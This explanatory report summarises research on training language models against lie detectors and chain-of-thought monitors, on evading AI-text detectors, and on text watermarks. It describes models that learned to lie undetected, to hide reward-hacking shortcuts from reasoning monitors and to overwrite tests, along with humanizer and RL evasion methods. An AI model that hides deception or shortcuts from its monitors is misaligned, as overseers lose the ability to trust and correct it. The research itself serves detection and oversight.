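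This makes the honest result less reassuring than it looks, since a better learner should need a better detector. The second reward model, which had more information to learn from, did require one: models became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. (The main results put the ordinary figure at 70 to 75%, so the exact switching point is uncertain.)

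### Trying out answers, and staying close to home

With the same detector, DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average, and never in more than 65% of answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the experiment from FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave work. The DPO models also lied gradually more as the detector got worse, while GRPO models switched abruptly to lying. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO models mostly learned how often raters preferred lies in general, and were largely unable to tailor their lies to the detector.

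This protection has a price, because on-policy training usually gives better results, and that is the reason developers use it.

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that a stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from an earlier version of itself, also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from 95% to as little as 25%. Lambert derives a formula that may explain the drop. If the reward model had learned the rewards exactly, an undetected lie would score 1 more than the truth, and training to the optimum would multiply the odds of telling one by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 that is a factor of about 7, which would raise the rate of such lies from 4% to 24%. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiment, the factor is about 22,000, which would bring almost any starting rate close to 100%.

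With a detector that caught 91% of lies, β mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. So the KL penalty helped most where the detector was too weak to produce honesty without it. The penalty's benefit also depends on the starting model, which rarely lied in this experiment. If the starting model had lied habitually, penalizing drift away from it would preserve the lying.

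Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of text. They also advise keeping other monitors out of training and using them to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

### What became of the tell

A penalty can remove most of a fault and hide the rest, as happened in the model trained with the 95% detector. The original Llama lied in 22% of its answers, often because the conversation included an instruction to lie or because the lie was harmless. After training, it lied in 8%. Some of this improvement may come from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated preferred answers, because it already lied little after that stage. But Cundy and Gleave found that the detector used in training missed nearly all the lies that remained after GRPO.

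Suppose the detector would have caught 95% of the original model's lies. Out of 1,000 answers, 220 would have been lies, and 11 of those would have gone undetected. After training, 80 are lies, but nearly all of them go undetected. Training therefore helps a user who never checks anything but harms one who looks up every flagged answer and trusts the rest. These numbers are rough because GPT-4o's labels, which were used to count the lies, differed from human judges' labels on 9% of answers, more than the 8% counted as lies after training.

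In the model trained with the 57% detector, the fault got far worse, while its surface sign became weaker but did not vanish. Almost all the model's lies scored below the threshold used during labelling, but many still scored well above truthful answers to the same questions. A lower threshold would therefore catch a good number of them, but would also raise more false alarms. This makes sense because the reward depended on whether a lie scored above or below the threshold, so once a lie was below it, the model gained nothing by making it look more like the truth.

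A lower threshold is more useful for the model that lies constantly than for one that lies occasionally. The DPO model's scores were also elevated, but 85% of its answers were true, and Cundy and Gleave expect a lower threshold to produce mostly false alarms. They did not publish an AUROC for the trained models' answers, so it is hard to say how much of the detector's original AUROC of 0.993 remained.

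Some of the escape may also have come from a slight change in the content of the answers. Of three sample answers to one question from a GRPO model, the one that admitted part of the truth had by far the lowest score, and the most direct lie had the highest, at 0.12. Three answers are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, a model has to make its lies milder to pass a detector that responds to content, which it would not have to do to pass a detector of stock phrases.

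### When false alarms teach the model

In the main experiment, a careful rater reviewed every flagged answer, so a truthful answer kept its reward of 1 even if the detector flagged it. This review is expensive. In a typical setting with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the truthful answers produces 48,600 flags. Cundy and Gleave therefore tried a cheaper version that skips the review and gives −1 to every flagged answer.

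Results were similar when the detector caught between 50 and 90% of lies, and included mostly honest models between 80 and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, and at 95% one of the models lied much more than the others. To catch that many lies, the detector needs a low threshold, so it also flags many truthful answers. The reward model learns from the penalties on those answers what the detector responds to apart from lying. If the detector caught every lie, the best policy under these rewards would be to tell the truth in a form the detector doesn't flag. That would be harmless for users, but it would still train the model to avoid the detector's cues.

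These preliminary results suggest that a developer can't just raise a detector's sensitivity to reach the 90% needed in the main results, unless someone checks what it flags.

### How far the result carries

The experiment used one set of conversations, with raters that followed a fixed rule. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and had already learned to be honest in ordinary use. Cundy and Gleave compared models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, though all three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. They expect the same factors to matter elsewhere, but they don't expect the switching points to be the same. The conversations also included no measure of usefulness, so the experiment could not show whether honesty made answers less useful.

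Another limit matters more for fabrication. The model was always given the truth, so it could answer honestly by repeating what it had read. A model that invents a reference usually has no true one to give, so the honest answer is "I don't know", which raters tend to mark down. Honesty may then be harder to train than it was here. The detector might also work less well, since it was trained to detect answers that contradict known facts, and when a model is guessing there may be no such facts to contradict.

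The 90% requirement looks hard to meet outside a single data set. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers from open models in 12 settings that can lead a model to lie, for instance by denying an ability it has or agreeing with a user against its own stated belief. They trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to recognize half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model without this training whether the answer was a lie.

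Suppose that the detector's scores for lies and for truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of lies would also flag about 63% of truthful answers. Careful raters who reviewed every flag would have to read most of the data, but without that review, the developer would penalize most truthful answers. At an AUROC of 0.95, catching 90% of lies would flag about 15% of truthful answers.

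Training detectors on one kind of false claim of inability carried over to another kind, but training them on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between settings predicted a detector's success better than a shared intent to deceive did. This means the detectors had learned the wording typical of each setting, which is the part of a lie that a model can most easily change.

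There are two reasons not to take these scores as final. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on lies from these settings with no special training, so a strong general model may succeed where a specialized detector fails. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In the lie detector experiment, the penalty applied to the false answer itself. A penalty can also apply to something that only accompanies the fault, such as a model's description of what it is about to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for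 shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before its solution.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

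If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as their signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement of about 10%, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement of 61%, even though the total number of shortcuts had increased.

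By the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning, although it used the usual terms for them much less often. It may have been mentioning them more briefly or describing them in other words. If so, a new sign had partly replaced the old one, and a monitor that interprets the reasoning would have lost much less of its ability to detect shortcuts than one that searches for a list of words.

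Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, because a model that earns reward from shortcuts tends to learn more of them anyway. The penalty therefore removed some of the mentions but not the shortcuts themselves, though it may not have made the shortcuts more frequent.

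Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported a similar outcome at OpenAI in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in toy tasks, penalizing any mention of cheating in only the final answer also removed such mentions from the reasoning.

The size of the effect probably depends on how much control a model has over what it writes while reasoning. Cheng points to a benchmark of this ability on which Google's Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's. The strongest of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out before the benchmark existed, so nobody knew at the time how well it could control its written reasoning.

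With the lie detector, a model penalized for false answers must tell the truth or find a lie that passes, and a good detector lets few lies through. A model penalized for its reasoning, by contrast, only has to leave something out, and the shortcut earns as much as before. In the payoff model, this disguise loses it almost no reward. A KL penalty may not help in this case and could even hurt, because it would hold the reasoning close to that of a model that takes no shortcuts while a strong reward for shortcuts changed the solutions.

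### Penalties that follow the fault

Results are better when the monitor checks for the misconduct itself. *Steering RL Training* and its conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, describe a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could pass programming tasks by overwriting the tests. When a monitor with access to the ground truth penalized this cheating, or removed examples of it from the training data, the model largely stopped cheating and programmed at least as well as a model trained without the loophole. Less accurate monitors still reduced the cheating, but the model programmed less well.

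Some of the less accurate monitors were made by adding errors to ground-truth monitors. If those errors were random, the model could not learn which cheats would pass, and even a mediocre monitor would discourage all of them equally. A real detector's errors follow patterns that a model can learn. That difference may explain why a detector that missed 43% of lies led to so much lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, even though the rewards favoured honesty on balance.

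*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If violations still increase the agent's expected reward after penalties, more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. A better monitor helps, but as long as it is imperfect, the incentive to evade it remains. The paper is right about where training leads if it runs long enough, but the honest models that Cundy and Gleave obtained show that training can stop well short of that point.

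Random checks change the incentive because an answer's wording doesn't affect its chance of being checked. If careful raters review a random share *q* of the answers and always recognize a lie, every lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3*q*, however it is worded. Telling the truth therefore earns more once *q* exceeds one third.

Careful labels are expensive. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which one in ten is a lie, and a cheap detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Building the detector and reviewing its flags takes 18,000 careful labels, and the average reward for a lie is then −0.4. If the same 18,000 labels were spread at random, they would cover 15% of the answers, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, higher than for a truthful answer. Using the labels with a detector therefore discourages lying much more effectively, as long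 as the model doesn't learn to fool the detector.

A heavier penalty could make up for rare checks. If a caught lie scored −18 instead of −1, checking just over 5% of answers would be enough. Heavy penalties are risky with a detector because of false alarms, but a rater who compares answers with the facts should raise fewer of them. Raters still make mistakes, though, and a large, rare penalty is a noisy training signal.

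## Do detectors of machine-written text keep up with text tuned to escape them?

A detector of machine-written text has to work against anyone who wants to evade it, whereas Cundy and Gleave's lie detector faced one model at a time. People can run a draft through one humanizer (a tool that rewrites text to escape detection) after another until the draft's detection score drops. The companies that sell detectors can retrain them in response. The best detectors currently make very few mistakes on undisguised text, but the same detector may catch nearly all the text from one humanizer and almost none from another.

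### How the two kinds of detector work

Pangram and GPTZero, two widely used commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on large collections of texts labelled as human or machine-written. Such classifiers can pick up any habit that the machine texts share, including habits that nobody has named. Preference training gives chat models many of these habits. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) confirmed that Pangram mostly misses text from base models, which have had no such training. Preference training, which can make errors harder to spot, therefore also makes text easier to identify as machine-written.

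Predictability tests need no labelled examples. They rely on a tendency that Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, describe: language models assign higher probabilities to machine-written text than to human writing. The usual measure is perplexity,

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the testing model gives to the *i*-th word, given the words before it. If every word gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if every word gets 1/50, it is 50. Machine-written text usually has a lower perplexity because the model that wrote it mostly chose words that similar models also consider likely.

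An unusual topic raises a text's perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote it, so newer tests correct for this. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under one model with the perplexity that a second model's predictions would have under the first. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability a model gives each word with the probabilities it gives the alternatives. Both tests can still mistake plain, predictable English written by a person for machine-written text.

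### Accuracy on undisguised text

Jabarian and Imas (2025) provide some of the best evidence in favour of detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four models (GPT-4.1, two versions of Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a matching set. The table gives the errors when a detector flags every passage that scores 0.5 or more.

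| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on output from the long-outdated GPT-2, flagged nearly everything as machine-written. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the model and the genre. A detector that nobody updates can become almost useless even if nobody tries to evade it.

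Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it can accept and set the detector's threshold to stay under that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without missing many more machine-written passages. At a cap of 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of the passages from most models.

The sample is too small to confirm such a low false positive rate. If the actual rate were 0.15%, Pangram would flag none of 1,992 human passages about one time in twenty. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and some of these extracts contain no full stops, so they were probably easy to distinguish from a modern model's prose. But Pangram did almost as well on news and reviews, so the novels don't explain its success.

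Other tests had similar results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* covers a test with 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most 0.7% of plain machine-written text, and only Originality.ai flagged any human passages (3.8%). The detectors missed far more when the models had samples of an author's writing to imitate.

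Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine-written passage through a humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages and missed only a few more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer passages and up to 21% of short ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got nearly the opposite result for Pangram with another humanizer, Undetectable AI. They had a model rewrite or replace the abstracts of 642 research papers. Pangram caught 81% of the machine versions of older abstracts and 87% of those of recent ones. After the humanizer rewrote them, Pangram caught only 1.5% and 3.4%. GPTZero's detection rate fell from around 60% to 4%. Karr and colleagues tested only one setting of one humanizer, on short, formal texts, and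 did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Still, the contrast shows that a detector's success against one humanizer is a poor guide to its success against another.

### Readers who know the models

People with enough experience of AI writing can detect it as well as the best software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed 300 non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written, to five people who often used language models to write or edit. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one article. Four people without this experience did little better than guessing on the first batch, flagging 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones. They were nearly as confident as the experts.

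The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, whereas the experts knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than models, although people make more errors.

In the hardest test, OpenAI's o1-pro wrote 30 articles with instructions meant to make them seem human-written. The experts' vote caught all 30. Pangram caught 27, GPTZero 14, Fast-DetectGPT 7 and Binoculars 2. A version of Pangram designed for humanized text caught 29, but it wrongly flagged three of the 30 human articles, while the standard version flagged two.

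Individual experts were less reliable than the group's vote. One caught 26 of the 30 undisguised articles by GPT-4o but none of the humanized ones by o1-pro, because that reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another caught 27 of the humanized articles but also flagged seven of the 30 human ones. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article, which is more than most institutions could pay routinely, while a Pangram check costs about two cents.

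The experts' skill was also hard to write down. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guide for GPT-4o, which then detected 24 of the 30 undisguised o1-pro articles but only one of the 30 humanized ones. The experts may have used cues they did not put into words, or weighed the listed cues in ways the guide did not describe.

### Training a model against detectors

A language model can learn to escape detectors, as Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues reported in a 2024 conference paper, *Language model detectors are easily optimized against*. *AuthorMist* (2025) trained rewriting models, each against a single detector. The model trained against Originality.ai escaped detection 95% of the time on average across all the detectors tested, most of which it had not encountered in training.

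*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a small model to paraphrase machine-written text, with a reward for low scores from two detectors and a much smaller one for keeping the meaning. It then tested the model on 14,656 machine-written texts against those two detectors and two others, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught.

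| Detector | In the training? | Untouched text | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

The evasion carried over almost completely to Binoculars and largely to MAGE, which was a classifier and the only strong detector in the group. The other three detectors missed most machine-written text even before the rewriting. Ranganath and Ramesh tested no commercial detectors, so their results do not show how Pangram would have done.

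A language model acting as judge also scored the rewrites much lower than ordinary paraphrases, with 2.5 versus 3.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.6 versus 4.1 for preserving the meaning. Errors in the original could survive too. In one sample, a text about cars has electricity flowing from the battery to the alternator, which is backwards, and the rewrite keeps the mistake in smoother prose.

Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a model to write undetectable text from the start, in a system called SHADE. The classifier used in training classified 1 of 66 texts as human-written before training and 65 of 66 afterwards. The system could make up to ten attempts at each text and keep the best. With a single attempt, only 39 were classified as human-written.

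SHADE's texts escaped detection by becoming shorter and simpler. Their average length fell from 551 words to 374, and the share of repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. The proportion of distinct words fell from 0.48 to 0.41, although shorter texts normally have a higher proportion. In a contest against detectors that SHADE had not trained on, its two entries came sixth and seventh. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that SHADE had partly learned the weaknesses of one classifier and that its success did not mean its writing was more human.

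In their experiment, the model degenerated into repeating the same tokens when trained with no KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.05, 65 of 66 texts passed, and with 0.10, 53 did. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, a penalty weight of just 0.05 cut the number from 53 to 6. Escaping this classifier evidently takes a large change in how the model writes.

### Wording from an untuned model

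Dhingra and Pruthi found a way to escape detection that lowers quality much less. In their system, Claude Opus 5 plans an answer but assembles most of the wording from text that a base model wrote. They tested it on four kinds of task, with 100 examples of each. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and the Pangram score is the average share of an answer that Pangram 4 attributes to AI.

| Task | Quality | Pangram score |
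|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | 1.00 → 0.89 | 100% → 6% |
| Answering from a document | 0.82 → 0.88 | 13% → 3% |
| Following exact instructions | 0.96 → 0.94 | 97% → 23% |
| Answering health questions | 0.70 → 0.62 | 100% → 66% |
| Average | 0.87 → 0.83 | 77% → 24% |

Answers from a document contributed little to the fall because Pangram rarely flagged them in the first place. Health answers remained the easiest to detect. Claude had instructions to put accuracy first and often couldn't find enough suitable text from the base model, so it wrote more of the answer itself.

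Older rewriting tools did much worse in the same comparison. One paraphraser lowered the average Pangram score to 44% but cut average quality to 0.37. Among answers based on a document, the share fully supported by that document fell from 82% to 0.5%. This measure is strict, since a single unsupported sentence fails an answer. Even so, the paraphraser made the text much less trustworthy as well as harder to detect. Sadasivan and colleagues had found that paraphrasing mostly preserved content, but they used more lenient measures.

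Retraining seems to help against base-model text. Pangram 4 attributed 24% of the assembled answers to AI, while version 3.3.2 attributed 5% of the same answers. Pangram's technical report excludes base-model text from the detector's scope, and Dhingra and Pruthi urge companies to include such text in their training data. They leave open whether such training will keep working as base models grow. If base models come to write almost exactly as people do, the limit Sadasivan and colleagues proved will apply no matter how much a company retrains its detector.

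### Writers who change their words

Many people who suspect that a text is machine-written use no software and look for words and habits they have read about. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of such signs, which anyone can turn into instructions for a model. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" when revising abstracts, which made the words rarer but did not eliminate them. Dhingra and Pruthi told Claude to avoid the stylistic tells of AI writing in general. The average score from the classifier Pangram rose slightly, from 77% to 82%, and the quality of the answers fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Such instructions may be enough to get past a reader with a checklist, but the classifier evidently relies on other features.

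Writers do seem to avoid words that become notorious. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate" declined after researchers pointed them out, while "significant" and "additionally", which the two had themselves linked to ChatGPT in a paper with far fewer citations, continued to spread. This suggests that publicity matters, but "significant" is so common that it would arouse little suspicion anyway.

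"Delve" has also become rarer outside the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues counted. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes an analysis of 18,989 abstracts, in which the word appeared in 2.75% of those from 2024 and 0.12% of those from the first part of 2026. The analyst, Fırat Mıhcı, founded a company that offers a humanizer and so has an interest in making detection look hopeless, but the trend agrees with other counts.

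Most words that surged in research papers after 2022, however, did not drop back as "delve" did. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged and did not drop back, including "underscore" and "emphasize", while only 71 rose and then dropped. Another 199 declined, among them plain words such as "good" and "happen". Some of the 796 may have spread for reasons other than AI, such as new research topics. But the changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics, which fits what is known about where researchers use AI most.

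Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, looked at the 100 words whose use changed most in each of several three-year periods. More style words rose and then fell in use between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period they examined. They do not claim to know whether writers or newer models caused the falls.

They also use a mathematical model to show that detection can lead people to use AI more. Suppose a writer finds that AI improves the structure of an essay but fills it with stock phrases. Without a detector, removing the phrases isn't worth the effort, so the writer uses AI sparingly. With a detector, the writer has to remove them anyway, so they are less of a reason to limit AI use, and the writer may use it for more of the essay. Other writers may use AI less to avoid being caught, and so produce worse essays. The model assumes that writers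 know exactly what the detector will flag, which is more realistic when the detector looks for a notorious word than when it is a commercial classifier.

Some writers add errors on purpose. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention automated tools that insert typos to make text look less polished. This tactic could work on informed readers in particular, since the experts in Russell and colleagues' study knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do. If the tactic becomes common, errors will be weaker evidence of a human author.

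Authors find it harder to control how often they use very common words. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that "the" and "of" have become rarer in abstracts and that most language models use them less than people do. Geng and Trotta report a similar decline for "is" and "are". An author who deletes "delve" is unlikely to think of adding back a few uses of "the". These shifts are too small to identify the author of one abstract, but they can help researchers estimate how much AI writing a large collection contains.

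Mıhcı also points out that when someone publishes humanized text under their own name, a company may later collect it as an example of human writing and train its detector to accept such text. Companies can avoid this by using only human texts from before ChatGPT, as Jabarian and Imas did in their test. But if people now write more like AI, a detector trained on old texts may wrongly flag their work.

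### False accusations

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations comes from early detectors. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The average fell to 11.6% after an AI system revised the essays.

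The newer detectors that Karr and colleagues tested did far better on text that was certainly human. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the authors probably used AI, so these are not confirmed false positives. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. That gap could reflect different use of AI. But the detectors also tended to give higher scores to text with more long and academic words, so some theologians may write in a style that raises the score.

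Permitted editing causes trouble more often. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, without giving it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were accurate in that a machine had changed the wording. But if a school allows students to polish their own work with AI, punishing them for such a flag would be unjust. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI is also much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then uses a good humanizer. The edits went beyond correcting grammar, so simple corrections may well be flagged less often.

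Human editing can also change the scores, making a text look more or less suspicious depending on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some of the 13 detectors scored the edited versions lower and others scored them higher, and in seven the change was large enough to matter in practice.

Humanizers also make a flag weaker evidence against the people flagged. Suppose a school receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, and uses a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

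| | No humanizer | All machine essays humanized |
|---|---|---|
| Machine essays caught | 980 (98%) | 30 (3%) |
| Human essays flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Share of flagged essays that are human | 4% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged essays that are machine-written | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 196 | 6 |

The detector is equally likely to flag an honest student's essay in both cases, but in the second, most of the accused students are innocent. A clean result also means very little there, because 9.8% of the unflagged essays are machine-written, compared with 10% of all essays. Karr and colleagues advise schools to look at drafts and revision histories and to ask students to explain their work, instead of relying on the score alone.

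### Whether the tells vanish

Single words can lose nearly all their value as tells, as "delve" has, but some of the methods that defeated detectors introduced new tells. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.055 on StealthRL's rewrites, which means it nearly always rated a rewrite as less machine-like than a human text. Reversing the detector, so that it flags the texts it normally rates most human, would raise the AUROC to 0.945, compared with the 0.705 that Binoculars achieved on the untouched machine text.

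A reversed detector, which Ranganath and Ramesh did not test, would miss ordinary machine text unless combined with the usual version. A rewriting model could also learn to stay within the normal human range. But the result shows that a text can escape a detector by being odd in a new way. SHADE's short, repetitive texts are odd in yet another way, so a company would need samples from each tool to learn what to look for.

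Text from base models comes closest to having no tells, because it lacks the tuning that produces many of them. Using base models currently raises the price of an answer by up to 30 times. That would matter to a spammer who needs thousands of texts, but much less to a student who needs one essay, since even the most expensive answers in Dhingra and Pruthi's test cost less than four dollars on average.

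## Does a planted watermark outlast attempts to remove it?

Detectors that rely on accidental tells work only while machine text differs from human text, and text from base models may one day be too close to distinguish. A watermark avoids this problem because the provider creates the difference on purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) contrasts watermarks with accidental tells such as AI models' overuse of the word "quietly", which any reader can notice and a developer can try to train away. A watermark consists of many choices between words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". Normally a random number settles each choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words settle it. Anyone with the key can later check whether the choices match it.

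The limit Sadasivan and colleagues proved is much less of an obstacle to detecting watermarks, because someone with the key can tell marked text from human text even when nobody else can. But a watermark is evidence only of authorship, not of whether the text is true.

### How a green list marks a text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in 2023. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, the program that runs the model repeats four steps for every token:

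1. It uses the last *h* tokens and the secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator colours a share γ of the model's vocabulary green and the rest red.
3. The program raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount.
4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores. It chooses green tokens more often than before, but can still choose a red one that is clearly the best.

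To test a text, someone with the key works out the green list again at each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require access to the model. If the text has *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count expected by chance. For example, suppose a text of 200 tokens has 90 green ones, with γ = 0.25. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so *z* is about 6.5. If the threshold is 4, the normal curve implies that about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that more do in practice, because the formula is only approximate.

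### What editing does to the score

Someone who doesn't know the key might replace half of the 200 tokens at random. If the green list is the same throughout the text, about 45 of the 100 surviving tokens and about 25 of the 100 new ones will be green. That total of 70 lowers *z* to 3.3, below the threshold. An 800-token text that loses half its tokens in the same way still has about 280 green tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance, so *z* is 6.5. Quadrupling the length doubles the score because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to its square root.

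That calculation assumes a fixed list, which is a later variant according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). In the original method, the list depends on the preceding tokens, so replacing one token also changes the lists for the tokens that follow it. If each list depends on one preceding token, a token still counts towards the surplus only when it and its predecessor both survive. When half the tokens are replaced at random, this happens a quarter of the time, and the 200-token text has about 60 green tokens. If each list depends on *h* preceding tokens, the same replacement divides the score by 2^(*h*+1).

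| Preceding tokens that set the list (*h*) | *z* for 200 tokens | *z* for 800 tokens | Tokens needed for *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed list) | 3.3 | 6.5 | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 76,800 |

Lighter edits remove much less of the watermark. With *h* = 4, replacing one token in ten leaves 59% of the surplus, enough for an 800-token text to score 7.7. The position of the edits also matters. If someone rewrites only the first half of the 200-token text, *z* for the whole text is about 3.3 whatever the value of *h*, and the untouched half alone scores 4.6. A detector could search for untouched stretches, but testing many stretches of each text would produce more false alarms.

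The fixed list withstands editing best, but outsiders can work it out more easily (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). A provider therefore has to trade resistance to editing against secrecy.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a tournament. At each step, the program draws several candidate tokens using the model's probabilities and gives each a number, called its g-value, that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances. The simplest detector computes the g-value of every token in a text and averages them.

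A tournament with one round and two candidates shows where the signal comes from. Suppose each word's g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the candidates are different words, at least one of them has a 1 three times in four, so the winner's average is 0.75. If they are the same word, the average is 0.5, as in unmarked text. When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the candidates match half the time and the average is 0.625. When only one word fits, as with "Mathematica" after "Principia" in Anthropic's example, the average stays at 0.5 and the word adds nothing to the signal. Across many contexts, the key gives the higher g-value to "grey" as often as to "overcast", so the watermark doesn't change how often either word appears.

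Factual passages therefore carry less of the mark. Some invented details may carry just as little. Huang and colleagues found that chat models often repeat the same invented name with high probability, and such a name would carry as little of the mark as a known fact. The watermark could still be a faint sign of unreliable output where a model that is guessing has more words to choose from, since the invented details would then carry more of the mark.

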